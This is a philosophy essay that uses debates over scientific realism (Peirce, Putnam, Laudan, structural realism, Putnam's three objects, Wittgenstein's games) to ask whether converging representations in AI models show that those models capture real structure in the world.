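In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. One of his examples was the speed of light, which scientists had measured in several ways, some by watching Jupiter's moons and others with apparatus on Earth. He expected their results to differ at first and then converge as each method improved.

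If this is what truth means, a scheme that all possible inquirers would eventually adopt has no equally correct rivals. But Peirce meant agreement reached by inquiry carried far enough, and he allowed that human stubbornness might keep an arbitrary opinion in place for as long as our species lasts. Agreement between actual models would therefore meet his standard only if no new sensor, dataset or design could upset it. That already requires possible pluralism to be false, so Peirce's definition cannot make the convergence argument succeed if the evidence covers only the models people have built.

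In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam argued instead from the success of science, which he said only realism does not make "a miracle". On his account, the terms of a mature science typically refer to real things, its laws are approximately true, and new theories keep the laws of old ones as limiting cases. Applied to AI models, the argument would be that if they all agree and predict well, they have probably got the world right. Putnam later gave up this kind of realism, and his example of the three things on a table comes from that later period.

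The philosopher Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) with a list of once-successful theories whose central terms, we now believe, referred to nothing. His best case is the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Ether theories explained reflection, refraction and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel used one to predict a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, and experiments found it. James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose terms refer, there were half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not.

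He also found theories that were unsuccessful even though what they described was real. Atoms exist, but atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years. Later theories also don't always keep the mechanisms of earlier ones. Copernicus dropped the equant, an off-centre point that Ptolemy had used to regulate the speeds of the planets.

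Laudan also objected that realists had not explained what approximate truth is. Suppose a theory counts as approximately true if it has more true consequences than false ones. All the consequences that anyone has tested could still be false, so approximate truth in this sense wouldn't explain success. His other objection was that the argument is circular. Anti-realists deny that true consequences are enough to show that a theory is true, yet realists ask them to accept realism because it has a true consequence, that science succeeds.

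Hardin and Rosenberg's *In Defense of Convergent Realism* (1982) offers two replies. The first is that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. On their view, Mendel's theory was close to the truth even though nothing quite matches his idea of a gene. The second is that a term can refer to whatever plays the right causal role. Scientists used the ether to explain much of what we now explain by the electromagnetic field, so "ether" may have referred to that field.

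Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, objected that the first reply removes the reason for trusting present theories. Hardin and Rosenberg judged Mendel by modern genetics, but if success is not a sign that terms refer, we have no grounds for thinking that the terms of modern genetics do. Laudan also thought the second reply too permissive, because two theories can address the same problem without being about the same things. Aristotle explained the fall of heavy bodies by their natural place, and Descartes explained it by vortices. If sharing a causal role were enough for reference, both would have been referring to Newtonian gravity.

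That is right about falling bodies, where the shared role is little more than "whatever makes them fall". It is less convincing about light, because Fresnel's equations for reflection and refraction survived in Maxwell's theory, and the ether itself contributed less to the earlier theory's predictions. Vickers (2013) examines a realist strategy that builds on such cases by claiming approximate truth only for the parts of a false theory that produced its success. It is hard to identify those parts in advance, instead of picking out whatever later science happened to keep.

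### What carries over from theories to models

For much of the nineteenth century, leading physicists agreed that light travels through an ether. They made excellent predictions but were wrong about what exists. Full agreement and predictive success can therefore coexist with a central error. The same applies quite directly to models. Even a single network can predict well and miss something central, as when a transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly without having learned Newton's laws.

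Laudan's historical record of theories that later scientists rejected is harder to carry over to machines, because there is no comparable record of mature machine schemes that people trusted and then had to give up. Unlike a theory, a kernel also contains no claims, such as that there is an ether, so we need an account of what the vectors represent before we can say that they have failed to refer. This protects the convergence argument from one of Laudan's objections, but a realist needs the same account to call the kernel true.

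The change of subject does give realists a clear meaning for "approximately accurate", because if a model assigns probabilities to events, we can measure how far these are from the actual frequencies. But Laudan anticipated a definition along these lines and noted that an anti-realist could accept it, since it only requires a theory to be nearly right about what we can observe. Realists want to claim that the theory is also nearly right about what we can't observe.

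Researchers can also remove a direction from a network's vectors and run it again to see whether its predictions get worse. This lets them separate the working parts from the idle ones. Historians cannot run such a test on Fresnel's theory. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws on the no-miracles argument to defend treating the features in a good explanation of a network as real. Removal experiments support treating them as real parts of the network. They give less support to the claim that a feature corresponds to a kind of thing in the world, since removing "dragon" would also make a model worse at predicting stories, even though dragons don't exist.

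The survival of Fresnel's equations suggests a more cautious realism. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes John Worrall's proposal that changes of theory preserve mathematical structure but often abandon the old theory's entities. Structural realists hold that science discovers this structure in nature, whereas structural idealists hold that people impose it on experience. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) applies a similar idea to the standard model of the universe. On this view, the model succeeds because it gets the pattern of correlations right, but its list of entities need not be literally true.

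This kind of realism suits alignment best, because a kernel contains only relations between items. If models agreed completely, succeeded at a wide range of tasks and had independent sources of data, it would be reasonable to think that the relations they agreed on were real. That would count against a relativist who held that every pattern of similarity is as good as any other, but not against one who held only that different lists of things can stand in those relations.

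### Three objects or seven

Putnam's example of three things on a table tests that second kind of relativism. A mereologist counts seven objects there, because she includes the sums of the things as well as the things themselves. In general, she counts 2ⁿ − 1 objects for n separate things.

Suppose a model represents A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1), and represents a sum by adding the vectors of its parts. Then A+B is (1, 1, 0) and B+C is (0, 1, 1), and their inner product is 1. All 49 entries in the kernel for seven objects (A, B, C and their four sums) can be calculated from the nine entries in the kernel for A, B and C. If two models both add vectors and have the same three-object kernel, they therefore also have the same seven-object kernel, and their alignment score is 1 in both cases. Researchers must decide how many objects to include before they can calculate the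 score.

Other evidence, such as the models' answers, could show which count they use, but not which count is correct. Training could not correct a model that counts sums as objects, because A+B weighs what A and B weigh together and is wherever they are, so including it changes no prediction. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" gives a reason to doubt that simplicity is independent of one's starting vocabulary, so the simplicity of the shorter list may not be a neutral reason to prefer it.

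The realist's best reply is that the two counts are compatible. Someone who uses the common-sense count can understand "there are seven objects" as "there are seven ways to choose one or more of the three things". The mereologist can understand "there are three objects" as "there are three objects that are not sums of others". Each can then accept everything the other says about the table. Physicists convert between the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian formulations of mechanics in much the same way, without concluding that a spring's motion depends on which one they use.

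Putnam accepted that such descriptions can be equivalent, but he argued that they conflict if we take them at face value, and that nothing in the situation settles which use of "object" is right. I think this gives each side some support.

The realist can say that once we specify what counts as an object, claims about objects are true or false whatever anyone believes, so truth does not depend on a scheme in any troubling way. The relativist can say that no list of objects is uniquely correct, and full convergence would not affect that claim.

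The reply from translation works only for schemes that can be translated into each other. Ptolemy and Copernicus disagreed about what moves, and translating between their systems doesn't remove that disagreement. In such cases the realist has to rely on success, and on evidence that one scheme continues to predict well where the other fails.

### Human practice or a patchwork of theories

A relativist can also accept the alignment data but dispute what the models are converging on. On the Wittgensteinian reading in *Reality and Practice*, they are converging on human practice, not on an ideal reality behind their training data. In Huh and colleagues' proof, the models converge only on a statistic of what occurs together in that training data.

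Wittgenstein's example of a category with no single common feature was "game". Koepke and colleagues add that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch built on this idea when she argued against a single ideal for each category. A simple case shows why we cannot tell from a kernel whether the members of a category share a common feature. Chess involves skill and competition, snakes and ladders involves competition and luck, and patience involves luck and skill. If each feature is one entry in a vector, the games are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Each has an inner product of 2 with itself and 1 with each of the others.

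The items (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) all share one essential feature, and each has one feature of its own. Their inner products are the same as those of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where each pair shares a feature but no feature is common to all three. A category with a common essence and one held together by overlapping similarities can therefore have identical kernels, and perfect alignment would be compatible with either.

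Evidence can still bear on the Wittgensteinian reading, however. The reading is most plausible if only models that learn from us converge fully, and much less plausible if models that learn from other sources arrive at the same kernel.

Another reading starts from physics, where the best description depends on the scale. At 30 metres per second, Newton's formula for momentum differs from Einstein's by about five parts in a thousand trillion, so either formula works in a model of road traffic. Robert Batterman argues in *The Devil in the Details* that theories are often connected less smoothly than this, so that one is not just an approximation to a deeper one. Ray optics, for example, treats light as travelling along lines and predicts infinite brightness where the lines bunch together, as on the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup. Wave theory accounts for the fine fringes that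 real light forms there, but physicists use the shapes from ray theory to explain how the fringes are arranged.

If reality is best described by a patchwork of such theories, every capable model might learn the same patchwork. The models would then agree completely, but each would use rays for one problem and waves for another. So models could fully converge and still each have several schemes. A defender of the Umwelt hypothesis could add that a model's task would determine which scheme it used.

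A realist can accept much of this, because theories that hold at different scales need not contradict each other. The realist can also ask why one set of representations works for so many unrelated tasks. A mistaken scheme may succeed at a narrow task, but each new task could expose its mistakes, so broad success is better evidence of real structure than a high score on one benchmark. The success of each theory in the patchwork also needs explaining. Wave theory partly explains why ray theory works, because it shows that rays are a good approximation when the wavelength is small compared with the objects in the light's path. Ray theory has no wavelengths in it, so it cannot explain when waves are needed.
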